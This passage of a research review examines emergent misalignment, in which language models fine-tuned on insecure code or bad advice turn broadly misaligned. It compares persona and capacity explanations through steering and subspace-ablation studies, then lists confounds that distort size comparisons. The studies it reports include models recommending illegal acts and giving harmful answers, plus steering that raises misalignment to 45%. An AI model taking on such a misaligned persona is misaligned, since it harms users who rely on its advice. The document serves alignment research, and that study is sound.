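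Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, and different training data activated different combinations. Training on obviously wrong advice made the sarcasm latents more active, while training on subtly wrong advice made one for understatement more active. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. The fine-tuned models therefore seem to express a mixture of characters.

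Wang et al. also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. If emergent misalignment were mainly a loss of safety training, fine-tuning should have changed this version less, because it had less safety training to lose. It could still have lost good conduct learned in other ways, so the result rules out only one form of the capacity account.

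The other result came from training on text written by people, such as ordinary Python functions. Some of these models also gave misaligned answers, but they became incoherent too, and good data caused nearly as much misalignment as bad data. The toxic persona latent was hardly active. This looks more like general damage, so GPT-4o seems able to show both kinds of side effect. In a size sweep, the misalignment rate alone would combine the two, but measuring the latent's activity could help researchers tell them apart. Vetter and colleagues have used similar steering tests on open models such as Gemma 2 9B.

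### A persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified the suspected cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt, then read the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the model's activations came from the description.

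Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, extreme sports and code, and extracted the four main directions of difference in each. Together, four such directions define a subspace, which contains every direction that can be built by combining them. If u₁ to u₄ and v₁ to v₄ are the directions for two domains, all of length 1 and at right angles within each set, the overlap between the subspaces is

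overlap = ¼ Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The model's layers have a width of 5,120, so each squared cosine between random directions averages 1/5,120, and the expected overlap between random subspaces is 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average overlap between the four domains was 0.513, 657 times as large.

A high overlap alone doesn't show that the subspace represents character. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal and casual language, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. But about 82% of the persona directions' shared core lay outside the shared core for style, so the two cores are largely distinct.

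Nadaf then intervened on the persona subspace during and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The table compares each intervention with its own control.

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% with nothing removed; 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Stop weight updates along the subspace during fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with normal updates |
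| Remove the subspace from activations after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Rises by 1.6% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activations | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector added |

The last effect grew with the strength of the intervention, with misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% at five increasing strengths. At least 98% of answers were coherent. The random controls show that disturbing the activations is not enough by itself. They also count against random crowding as the main cause, because if it were, one arbitrary subspace should matter about as much as another. However, the random subspace probably carried less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace did, and Nadaf didn't run a control that matched the two subspaces on this.

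Removing the subspace during training also eliminated the behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A measure of how often the model gave bad advice on its training topic fell from 0.902 to 0. This is a serious problem for the interpretation, because a model that hasn't learned to give bad advice on one topic has no bad advice to spread to other topics. The result fits a shared persona, but it also fits a subspace that the model needs to give bad advice of any kind. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

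A smaller experiment partly avoids this problem. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while removing a single persona direction, then stopped removing it when they tested the model. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction during training. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent programs, compared with 10.4% for the control. Removing the persona direction during training therefore cut misalignment in prose by more than half and left most of the insecure coding intact, though the rates are low and each condition had only one training run.

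Another of their experiments had the opposite result. When they steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model away from its persona direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Misalignment was 16 to 19% when they steered along random directions instead. One explanation is that training compensated for the constant push by moving the model further towards the persona, and the excess remained once the push stopped. Projection removes the direction without pushing the other way. Both results suggest that the persona direction is involved in the side effect, but a developer who tried to suppress that direction could make misalignment worse.

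### Inference or accumulation

Nadaf uses the experiments to compare two explanations of broad misalignment. The inference account is a version of the persona account, in which bad answers are evidence about their author. In the accumulation account, training changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour. This resembles the interference in the capacity account, but it doesn't assume that the model lacks capacity.

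Nadaf argues that the evidence favours inference because the subspace exists before training, removing it prevents the misalignment, and adding it is enough to cause misalignment. These findings are evidence against accumulation through arbitrary directions, but weaker evidence against overlap between related harmful features, because those features would also exist before training and could respond to the same interventions.

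In a more specific test, Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the log-probability of misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, on unrelated questions. In 69% of the 75 groups of questions, the step raised this relative log-probability more for insecure code than for the educational control, which presents the same code as teaching material. The inference account predicts this difference because only the apparent intent differs between the two datasets.

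But the difference was only about 7% of the rise common to both kinds of training. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary chat data had a larger effect than insecure code. After full training, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code. This reverses the result the educational control is known for. The first training step may reflect a little inference about intent, but that inference didn't determine this model's final behaviour.

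The two accounts also predict different effects from spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics. If the model is inferring an author's character, bad advice on four topics should be stronger evidence of bad character than the same amount on one. Nadaf found that a four-topic mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats. Summing the weight changes from four separately trained models raised it by 115.6 nats, and a benign mixture of the same size raised it by 115.2.

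The advantage over the combined weight changes reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers. The judge model rated 26.9% of the four-topic model's answers as misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for the single-topic models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The experiment offers some support for inference, but most of the change in probabilities also occurred with benign data. Nadaf accepts that accumulation may explain that part of the change.

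### Persona directions early in pretraining

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model already knows, pretraining should have created a representation of that character. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different stages of pretraining. For each of four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), they asked the model at each stage to continue text about a person called Alex, described as having either the trait or its opposite. They took the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the persona vector.

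Some usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached nearly its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. Early vectors also steered the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3. That is still far above the 0.016 typical of random directions in a layer 4,096 wide.

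The team found a broadly similar pattern in Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint was from 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But evil vectors from much of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so a direction that forms early doesn't necessarily keep its influence.

These results support one premise of the persona selection model, that characters exist before assistant training. They also suggest that if models with 7 or 8 billion parameters resist emergent misalignment, it isn't because they lack a representation of an evil character. The more likely reason is that narrow fine-tuning doesn't activate that representation strongly enough. Both models are about the same size, so the experiments don't show whether larger models form these vectors sooner or respond to them more strongly.

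### Evidence against a simple persona switch

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harm after fine-tuning depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. A model that had switched completely to an evil persona should instead behave badly on almost any topic where it had the chance. They tested 12 combinations of six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four data sets. The 822 test questions came from real chatbot conversations, and each could plausibly receive a harmful answer.

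For each question, they measured

distance = 1 − cos(h, m),

where h is the original model's activation at the end of the question and m is the average activation for the training prompts. They sorted the questions by distance, put them into groups of up to 20, and compared each group's average distance with its average harm score after fine-tuning. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, so questions further from the training data received less harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

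The relationship is probably weaker for individual questions, because averaging over groups removes much of the noise. The researchers also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of the four data sets (all but insecure code), the closest questions also tended to be more open-ended, which may have left more room for harmful answers.

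The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and insecure code as conversational advice, keeping the content the same. Advice caused more misalignment than code, and changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. A persona inferred only from the content should not depend so much on format, although a reader might also judge an author differently depending on whether the harmful advice appeared in a conversation or a function.

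The team tested the persona explanation more directly by comparing fine-tuned models with models that had been told to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The comparison used 2,000 unfiltered questions. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
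| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The average correlations support this conclusion, at −0.75 for fine-tuning, −0.08 for the evil prompt and 0.43 for the evil answers. But in Olmo, the evil prompt produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning. So a prompted persona can produce this pattern, and the difference between the methods depends on the model.

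The distance effect also fits more complex versions of the persona account, in which the model learns a character that behaves worse in some contexts than in others. Interference predicts the effect too, since it is strongest between examples with similar activations. The result therefore rules out a complete and uniform switch of persona, but does little to distinguish the capacity account from the persona account.

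The team also tested Soligo and colleagues' finding that different data sets produce the same misalignment direction. In Olmo, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medically trained model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

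This result and Nadaf's finding that code shares a persona subspace with the other domains could both be right despite their apparent conflict, because a model could have a common representation of reckless speakers and still use different parts of it after different training. Nadaf found the shared subspace by describing speakers to a model that had not been fine-tuned, while Li and colleagues took their directions from fine-tuned models. Nadaf did compare three fine-tuned models, but all three had learned from medical, financial or sports advice, for which Li and colleagues also expect similar directions.

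Drake and Eberstadt found partial sharing of this kind in Qwen2.5-32B. After they corrected for the tendency of all activations to point in similar directions, the cosine between the code and medical persona directions was 0.27. The other five pairs of data sets had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. The correction reduced the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04, so some of the high similarities in other studies may be weak evidence about persona.

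### Whether persona-model collapse fits the capacity account

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Davi Costa and Renato Vicente found further signs that harmful fine-tuning makes a model worse at keeping characters distinct. The models' answers to the moral questionnaire became more extreme as well as less consistent. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

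The researchers also looked for this damage inside Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 descriptions of characters, recorded its activations after each one, and measured how many directions the differences between characters occupied. Their measure was the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, PR is 10, and if it all lies along one, PR is 1. Moving every character equally far towards evil would leave PR unchanged, so a fall indicates something other than a uniform shift.

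In the final layer, insecure-code training reduced PR by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure-code training did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. This is modest evidence that the model lost distinctions near its output, and it comes from only one training run for each kind of code.

The loss of consistency after secure-code training fits the capacity account, but a general shortage of capacity should also have damaged other abilities. The knowledge test showed no such damage, and neither did a simple task of looking up a number in a table, on which all three versions of GPT-4o answered 300 out of 300 questions correctly.

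The loss of consistency also occurred in very large models. Costa and Vicente trained two mixture-of-experts models on good medical advice: Qwen3.5, with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, and Qwen3.6, with 35 billion total and 3 billion active. Consistency fell by 26% in both. If crowding caused the loss, the model with 11 times as many parameters should have lost less. Two models from different versions can't establish a trend, but this result doesn't support the capacity account.

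Costa and Vicente suggest that training on harmful answers makes the model's representations of "assistant", "helpful" and misaligned behaviour merge. That would be interference between related concepts, which a wider layer might not reduce. Persona-model collapse therefore fits a broad version of the capacity account, in which training on one thing disturbs another, better than it fits the claim that the disturbance comes from too little capacity.

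### Repeating the measurements across sizes

Drake and Eberstadt come closest to the missing comparison. They measured how the loss on insecure code changed when they pushed a model's activations towards its persona direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, the slope was −0.52, so moving towards the persona made the insecure code easier to predict, while a random direction had a slope of about zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the persona direction had little more effect than a random one.

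The misalignment rates followed a similar pattern. With rank-1 LoRA, insecure code made 10.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed at about 2% or below at every rank tested. This fits the idea that larger models use the persona as a shortcut for learning the task. However, the slope for secure code in the larger model was −0.37, so most of the effect wasn't specific to insecure code. The smaller model also became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

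In the 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, and full fine-tuning on the same data caused almost none. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing persona instead. The usual capacity account concerns the capacity of the model rather than that of the update. If Drake and Eberstadt are right, the capacity and persona accounts are partly complementary, because limited capacity in the update leads the model to use a persona.

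Comparing internal measurements across sizes is difficult because the layers have different widths. Drake and Eberstadt warn against comparing the slopes of their two models directly, since one has 3,584 dimensions and the other 5,120. One solution is to compare how models arrange the same set of characters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes work that did this with three models. In each, the characters differed most along a direction running from the default assistant to other roles, and the roles' positions along that direction had correlations above 0.92 between models.

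The next table lists what each study would need to measure at several model sizes, using the same training data and models that had learned the narrow behaviour equally well.

| Study | Quantity to measure at each size | How a trend would bear on the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Wang et al. | Increase in toxic persona activity, relative to its normal range | An increase with size would favour a stronger persona effect |
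| Nadaf | Share of misalignment prevented by removing the persona subspace, compared with a random one | A growing share would mean that larger models depend more on the subspace |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Change in behaviour when steering by a fixed fraction of the activations' length | A growing change would mean that persona directions influence larger models more |
| Li and colleagues | How quickly harm falls with distance from the training data | A slower fall would mean broader spread, whatever the mechanism |
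| Costa and Vicente | Fall in participation ratio after benign training | A smaller fall in larger models would favour the capacity account |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Loss slope along the persona direction, minus the slope for secure code | A steeper slope would favour the persona as a shortcut in larger models |

The measurement after benign training would be the cleanest test of the capacity account, because good answers are no evidence of a bad character. The toxic persona measurement would be the most useful complement, because researchers could check whether it rises in the same models where the general damage falls.

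## What else differs between small and large models in these comparisons

Small and large models rarely differ only in size. Small models usually see more pretraining text per parameter and lose more coherence when fine-tuned. Both differences can produce a false capacity trend, in which side effects shrink as models grow for reasons unrelated to capacity. Larger models often learn more from the same training, which can produce a false persona trend, where side effects grow with model size but the persona isn't the cause.

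### Family, post-training and release date

Many comparisons combine models from several developers, and the large ones may be newer than the small ones. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, changes with every release. If the larger models in a sample have had better safety training, misalignment will seem to fall with size, and it will seem to rise if the smaller ones have. Architecture can differ too, since most very large open models are mixtures of experts.

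Two models of the same size and family can react very differently to the same training if their post-training differs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways, then trained them to give consistent answers, for example across repeated samples or reworded prompts. This second step raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it by 0.2 points in the assistant version. The changes in emergent misalignment were much closer, at −2.6 points for the base version and −0.3 for the assistant version, so the gap between the two versions depends on which behaviour the researchers measure.

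Comparing sizes within one family removes some of the other differences, but developers sometimes train their small models to imitate a larger one, so models in the same family may still differ in more than size. The most reliable control is to give base models from one family the same assistant training before the narrow fine-tuning. An easier control is to estimate the trend only from differences within families, as Bowen and colleagues did.

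### Pretraining text per parameter

Developers often train every model in a family on roughly the same text, so the small models are trained on far more text per parameter, which may make them easier to damage in fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of the open model OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on a set of assistant conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a test of science questions, which put it at about the level of a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text.

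The researchers did not find this reversal in models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested up to 3 trillion training tokens. The larger size could be the reason, but those models had also been trained on much less text per parameter. A well-known estimate is that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. The table uses the sizes in the models' names.

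| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, earlier copy | 2.3 trillion | 2,300 |
| OLMo-1B, later copy | 3 trillion | 3,000 |
| OLMo-7B | up to 3 trillion | up to 429 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 trillion | 257 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

The two Llama models are nearly the same size, but the newer one was trained on seven times as much text per parameter. Comparisons between generations are therefore confounded by the amount of training text even when the sizes match.

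In a more controlled experiment, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning raised the loss on pretraining text more in models pretrained on more tokens. Adding random noise to the parameters had the same effect. They explain this with a simple network that learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Fine-tuning can only disturb features the network has already learned, so each additional feature adds to the possible damage.

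A defender of the capacity account could accept all this, since a small model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter should be short of capacity. But the trend would then depend on the ratio of training text to parameters, and it could disappear if developers trained larger models on proportionally more text.

If Alibaba trained all the Qwen2.5 sizes on the same text, the 3-billion-parameter model was trained on almost 11 times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion-parameter one, which could explain part of why the larger models forgot less. The size sweep by Bethune and colleagues avoids this problem because they kept tokens per parameter fixed. Their larger models were therefore trained on more text, which would put them at a disadvantage if total text is what makes models fragile, yet they still forgot less. Ramasesh and colleagues found that more pretraining data made smaller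 networks more resistant to forgetting, so the direction of this effect may depend on how much text a model has already been trained on.

Checkpoints saved during training offer a good control for differences in the amount of training text. A researcher could compare a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens with two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. The checkpoint at about 430 billion tokens has the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the larger model, and the one at 3 trillion was trained on the same amount of text.

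### One learning rate for several sizes

A learning rate that suits one model can be too low for another to learn much, or high enough to damage it. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned with LoRA reached an average accuracy of 77.6% at a learning rate of about 0.0002, but only 66.2% at 0.00005 and 61.1% at 0.0005. If the best rates for two model sizes differed by a factor of four, a shared rate could create a gap of about 11 points between models that were equally able to learn the task.

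For LoRA, the best learning rate seems to depend little on model size. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a best rate of about 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in two families. Using that rate for every model raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each one separately. A shared rate is therefore reasonable for LoRA size sweeps in that range, but not every value will work, since even 0.0005 was too high for LLaMA-2-7B in the other experiment.

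In full fine-tuning, by contrast, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/d, where d is the model's width, according to the theory in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026). A rate that is ideal at a width of 4,096 would be twice the ideal at 8,192. In the paper's experiments with one LoRA set-up, doubling the best rate could badly degrade training or make it fail, particularly in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

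There is a simple way to see why a shared rate is unfair to the capacity account in full fine-tuning. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, rescales the gradient so that every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. In a model with N parameters, the step then has a length of about η√N. The average damage to a well-learned skill from a random step was half the squared length times the average curvature of the old loss, which becomes

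damage ≈ ½ η² N × average curvature.

If the old loss curves sharply along a fixed number of directions, the average curvature falls as 1/N. The two factors of N then cancel, so at a shared learning rate the damage is the same in the larger model as in the smaller one. With a fixed number of layers, N grows as d², so a learning rate proportional to 1/d keeps the step length constant and restores the larger model's advantage. Real steps aren't random, but the sketch shows that "the same training" can move a larger model's weights further.

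Using the same learning rate for small and large models in full fine-tuning can hide a real capacity trend or create a false persona trend. Cutting the rate too much for larger models can create a false capacity trend or hide a real persona trend. Liu and Niehues cut the rate to a fifth for their larger Qwen model, which looks more like a fair correction than a bias, because that model is four times as wide as the smaller one and the theory would suggest a cut to a quarter.

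Africa and Mani changed several training settings along with model size. For emergent misalignment, their table of settings lists a learning rate of 0.0001 and three passes through the data for the smaller models, and 0.00005 and 20 passes for the models with 70 billion parameters. Another appendix gives different values for both. Consistency training reduced emergent misalignment in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters, compared with 61% of runs at smaller sizes, and its effect on cheating in graded tasks reversed at the larger size. The researchers call these results exploratory. Model size is only one possible reason for the differences, since 20 passes are much more training than three, even at half the learning rate.

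Tuning the learning rate separately for each model isn't a complete solution either. *Learning Rate Matters* compares nine variants of LoRA with the original and finds that their peak performance is within 1 to 2% once each has a suitable rate, so an apparent advantage at one setting can disappear after tuning. But the best rate for the task doesn't determine the side effects. GPT-4o learned insecure coding almost as well at a much lower rate, with far less misalignment. A better control is to train models of each size at several rates and compare side effects where they have learned the training task equally well, since equal numbers of steps don't produce equal learning.

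### One LoRA rank for several sizes

A LoRA of rank r on a square matrix of width d has 2rd parameters, and the matrix has d². The share is

2rd / d² = 2r / d.

A rank-32 LoRA adapter on a square weight matrix has 6.3% as many parameters as the matrix at a width of 1,024, 1.6% at 4,096 and 0.8% at 8,192. The same rank therefore gives a larger model more trainable parameters, but fewer relative to its existing parameters.

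Using the same LoRA rank for small and large models could bias the comparison in either direction. If the relatively smaller addition limits how much a large model can change, the model will forget less, which would look like a benefit of capacity. Kalajdzievski's finding that forgetting grew with rank makes this plausible. But if Drake and Eberstadt are right that a tight limit pushes training towards a ready-made persona, a fixed rank would make the larger model more misaligned. LoRA may also change different parts of different models. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, it left out attention layers.

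With the small data sets in most of these experiments, rank may not limit learning much. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* finds that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning across a range of data-set and LoRA sizes that covers most practical uses. Equal performance on the task doesn't guarantee equal side effects, though, so researchers should still vary the rank at each model size. This needn't require a new search for the learning rate, because Thinking Machines Lab finds that the best rate hardly depends on rank when the LoRA addition includes a factor of 1/r. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports the same, with best rates typically within a factor of two of one another. A researcher could compare rank 32 at a width of 4,096 with both rank 32 and rank 64 at a width of 8,192. If the size trend has the same sign in both comparisons,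 the choice of rank isn't its cause.

### Answers that the coherence filter removes

Small models often produce more incoherent answers after fine-tuning, so the standard protocol discards more of their answers. Which of two models has the higher rate of side effects can therefore depend on whether the rate is calculated over all answers or only those kept.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report the counts that show how much the denominator matters in practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two harmless but unusual data sets: 5,000 conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, and 200 ordinary answers with a scatological theme, such as facts about manure. The table adds two hypothetical models to show the reversal.

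| Model | Answers | Coherent | Coherent and misaligned | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (invented) | 1,000 | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| Large model (invented) | 1,000 | 950 | 57 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpopular tastes | 1,200 | 918 | 54 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scatological answers | 1,200 | 1,039 | 47 | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The small invented model is more misaligned than the large one by the usual measure, but less misaligned when misaligned answers are counted as a share of all answers. In the real cases, switching to the second measure doesn't change the order, but it shrinks the difference between the two fine-tuned models from 1.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

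Neither denominator is correct. Dividing by coherent answers can create a false capacity trend if a small model stays coherent mainly on the questions that invite bad answers. Dividing by all answers can create a false persona trend, because a model that produces gibberish has fewer chances to be coherently harmful. If none of the small model's 600 incoherent answers would have been misaligned had they been coherent, its misalignment rate is 4%, and if all of them would have been, it is 64%. For the large model, the same limits are 5.7% and 10.7%, so the coherence filter leaves much more uncertainty about the small one.

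For each model size, researchers could report the shares of responses that are coherent and aligned, coherent and misaligned, and incoherent, so that readers can distinguish differences in alignment from differences in coherence. They could also compare sizes at points in training where the models are equally coherent.

### Thresholds and judges

The misalignment rate depends on the cutoff score. Gupta and colleagues rescored the answers of a model that an earlier team had fine-tuned on a legal data set. Using the judge's single most likely score for each answer, they found that 26.87% of answers were misaligned when only scores below 30 counted, and 42.00% when scores of exactly 30 also counted, because about 15% of answers scored exactly 30. Averaging over the judge's possible scores, as in the standard protocol, gave 32.71% under either rule.

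Africa and Mani tested a wider range of thresholds on 509,453 scored answers. They compared 75 consistency-trained models with their versions from before that training.

| Threshold for misalignment | Runs in which misalignment fell | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | −1.6 |
| 25 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 30 | 97.3% | −4.3 |
| 35 | 96.0% | −6.7 |
| 40 | 96.0% | −6.7 |

The direction of the effect hardly depends on the threshold, but its size grows fourfold. The identical rows suggest that the judge mostly gave scores in multiples of ten, which would also explain why so many answers in the legal case scored exactly 30.

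This is more reassuring for comparisons of one model before and after a change than for comparisons of sizes, because small and large models may misbehave in different ways. Suppose a small model mostly gives careless advice that scores between 30 and 40, while a large one occasionally gives openly malicious answers that score below 20. The large model looks worse at a threshold of 20, but the small one may look worse at 40. Researchers can check for this by using the existing judge scores to recalculate the size trend at several thresholds.

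Changing the judge can also change the differences between models. When Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and took its most likely score, they found misalignment rates of 3.72% after training on unpopular tastes and 3.15% after scatological training. With GPT-5 mini, the rates for the same answers were 8.02% and 5.18%. The gap between the two models grew from 0.6 to 2.8 points. If studies of different model sizes use different judges, the judges alone could produce an apparent size trend, so the same judge should score models of every size.

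### Harmless training and the length of answers

Gupta and colleagues also object that researchers rarely rule out simpler explanations of emergent misalignment, including catastrophic forgetting. Training on their two harmless data sets produced about as much misalignment as an earlier study had found after training on misaligned code (4.01%). They didn't give a rate for the model before fine-tuning, which weakens the comparison. Domingues and colleagues found almost no increase in misalignment after training on their benign controls, so harmless data doesn't always have this effect. Unusual data may disrupt a model more than ordinary good answers do.

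If any unfamiliar training makes small models somewhat misaligned, their raw misalignment rates include general damage that larger models may largely avoid. This damage would be a real effect of capacity, but it could hide an increase with size in the misalignment caused by harmful content. Researchers can separate the two with a matched benign control at every size, provided that the good and bad answers are otherwise alike.

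In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a difference in answer length can confound a comparison between training datasets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and it stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery mostly disappeared, and the risky training could make the model misaligned again.

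The result weakens one argument for the persona account, that a model recovers quickly because its good character was still available. It doesn't overturn the similar finding by Wang et al., who used a different model and different data. Rao and colleagues tested only one model, so they don't show how the artefact varies with size. One possible explanation is that longer answers provide more tokens to learn from. If larger models learn faster from those tokens, an overlong benign control would change them more, and subtracting it would bias the trend. The direction of the bias would depend on whether the extra training made the control more aligned or only damaged it. Matching the number of tokens in each pair of answers removes the problem.

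### Few models and few runs

Even without any bias, a size trend across a handful of models can easily arise by chance. If size has no effect and no two models tie, the misalignment rates in a family with three sizes are equally likely to fall in any of six orders. One order rises steadily with size and one falls steadily, so a third of such families would show a perfectly consistent trend. With four sizes, one in twelve would.

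Correlations have the same weakness. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r between size and misalignment in n independent models is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)),

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. The table applies this to an observed correlation of 0.6. It also gives the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

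| Models | Smallest significant correlation | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.79 |

The true uncertainty is usually greater, because models from one family share data and methods and so aren't independent.

Repeated runs matter because training depends on chance, for example in the order of the examples. Suppose runs of the same model have misalignment rates with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two sizes then has a standard deviation of 7.1 points with one run each, but 3.2 points with five. A difference of 10 points would be unremarkable with one run each but strong evidence with five. Africa and Mani used five random seeds for their smaller models but only one for those with 70 billion parameters, because of the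 cost. This common compromise leaves the least evidence about the largest models, which matter most for establishing a size trend.

They also excluded runs in which the first fine-tuning failed to make the model misbehave. This is sensible when studying what happens to misbehaviour afterwards, but it would be a mistake in a size sweep. If small models more often fail to become misaligned, dropping those runs makes small models look more susceptible than they are.

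The small number of test questions similarly limits the evidence. Gupta and colleagues point out that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. Sampling a thousand answers to each gives a precise rate for those questions, but it doesn't show whether the size trend would hold for other questions.

### Which false trend each difference can create

A trend with model size is more convincing when the other known differences between the models would tend to weaken it. The table shows when each difference would tend to create a false trend.

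| Difference | False capacity trend | False persona trend |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Larger models have stronger safety training | Smaller models have stronger safety training |
| Pretraining text | Every size sees the same text, so small models see more per parameter | Larger models see more text per parameter |
| Learning rate | Researchers cut it too far for larger models | Full fine-tuning uses one rate for every size |
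| LoRA rank | A fixed rank limits how much larger models change | A fixed rank pushes larger models towards an existing persona |
| In-domain learning | Larger models learn less of the training behaviour | Larger models learn more of it |
| Incoherent answers | The rate is a share of coherent answers only | The rate is a share of all answers |
| Alignment threshold | It is high enough to count small models' careless answers | It is low enough to count only large models' malicious ones |
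| Starting scores | Researchers measure forgetting as a relative fall, and every size loses the same number of points | Small models start near guessing, so they have few points to lose |
| Failed runs | Researchers drop them, and small models fail more often | Researchers drop them, and large models fail more often |
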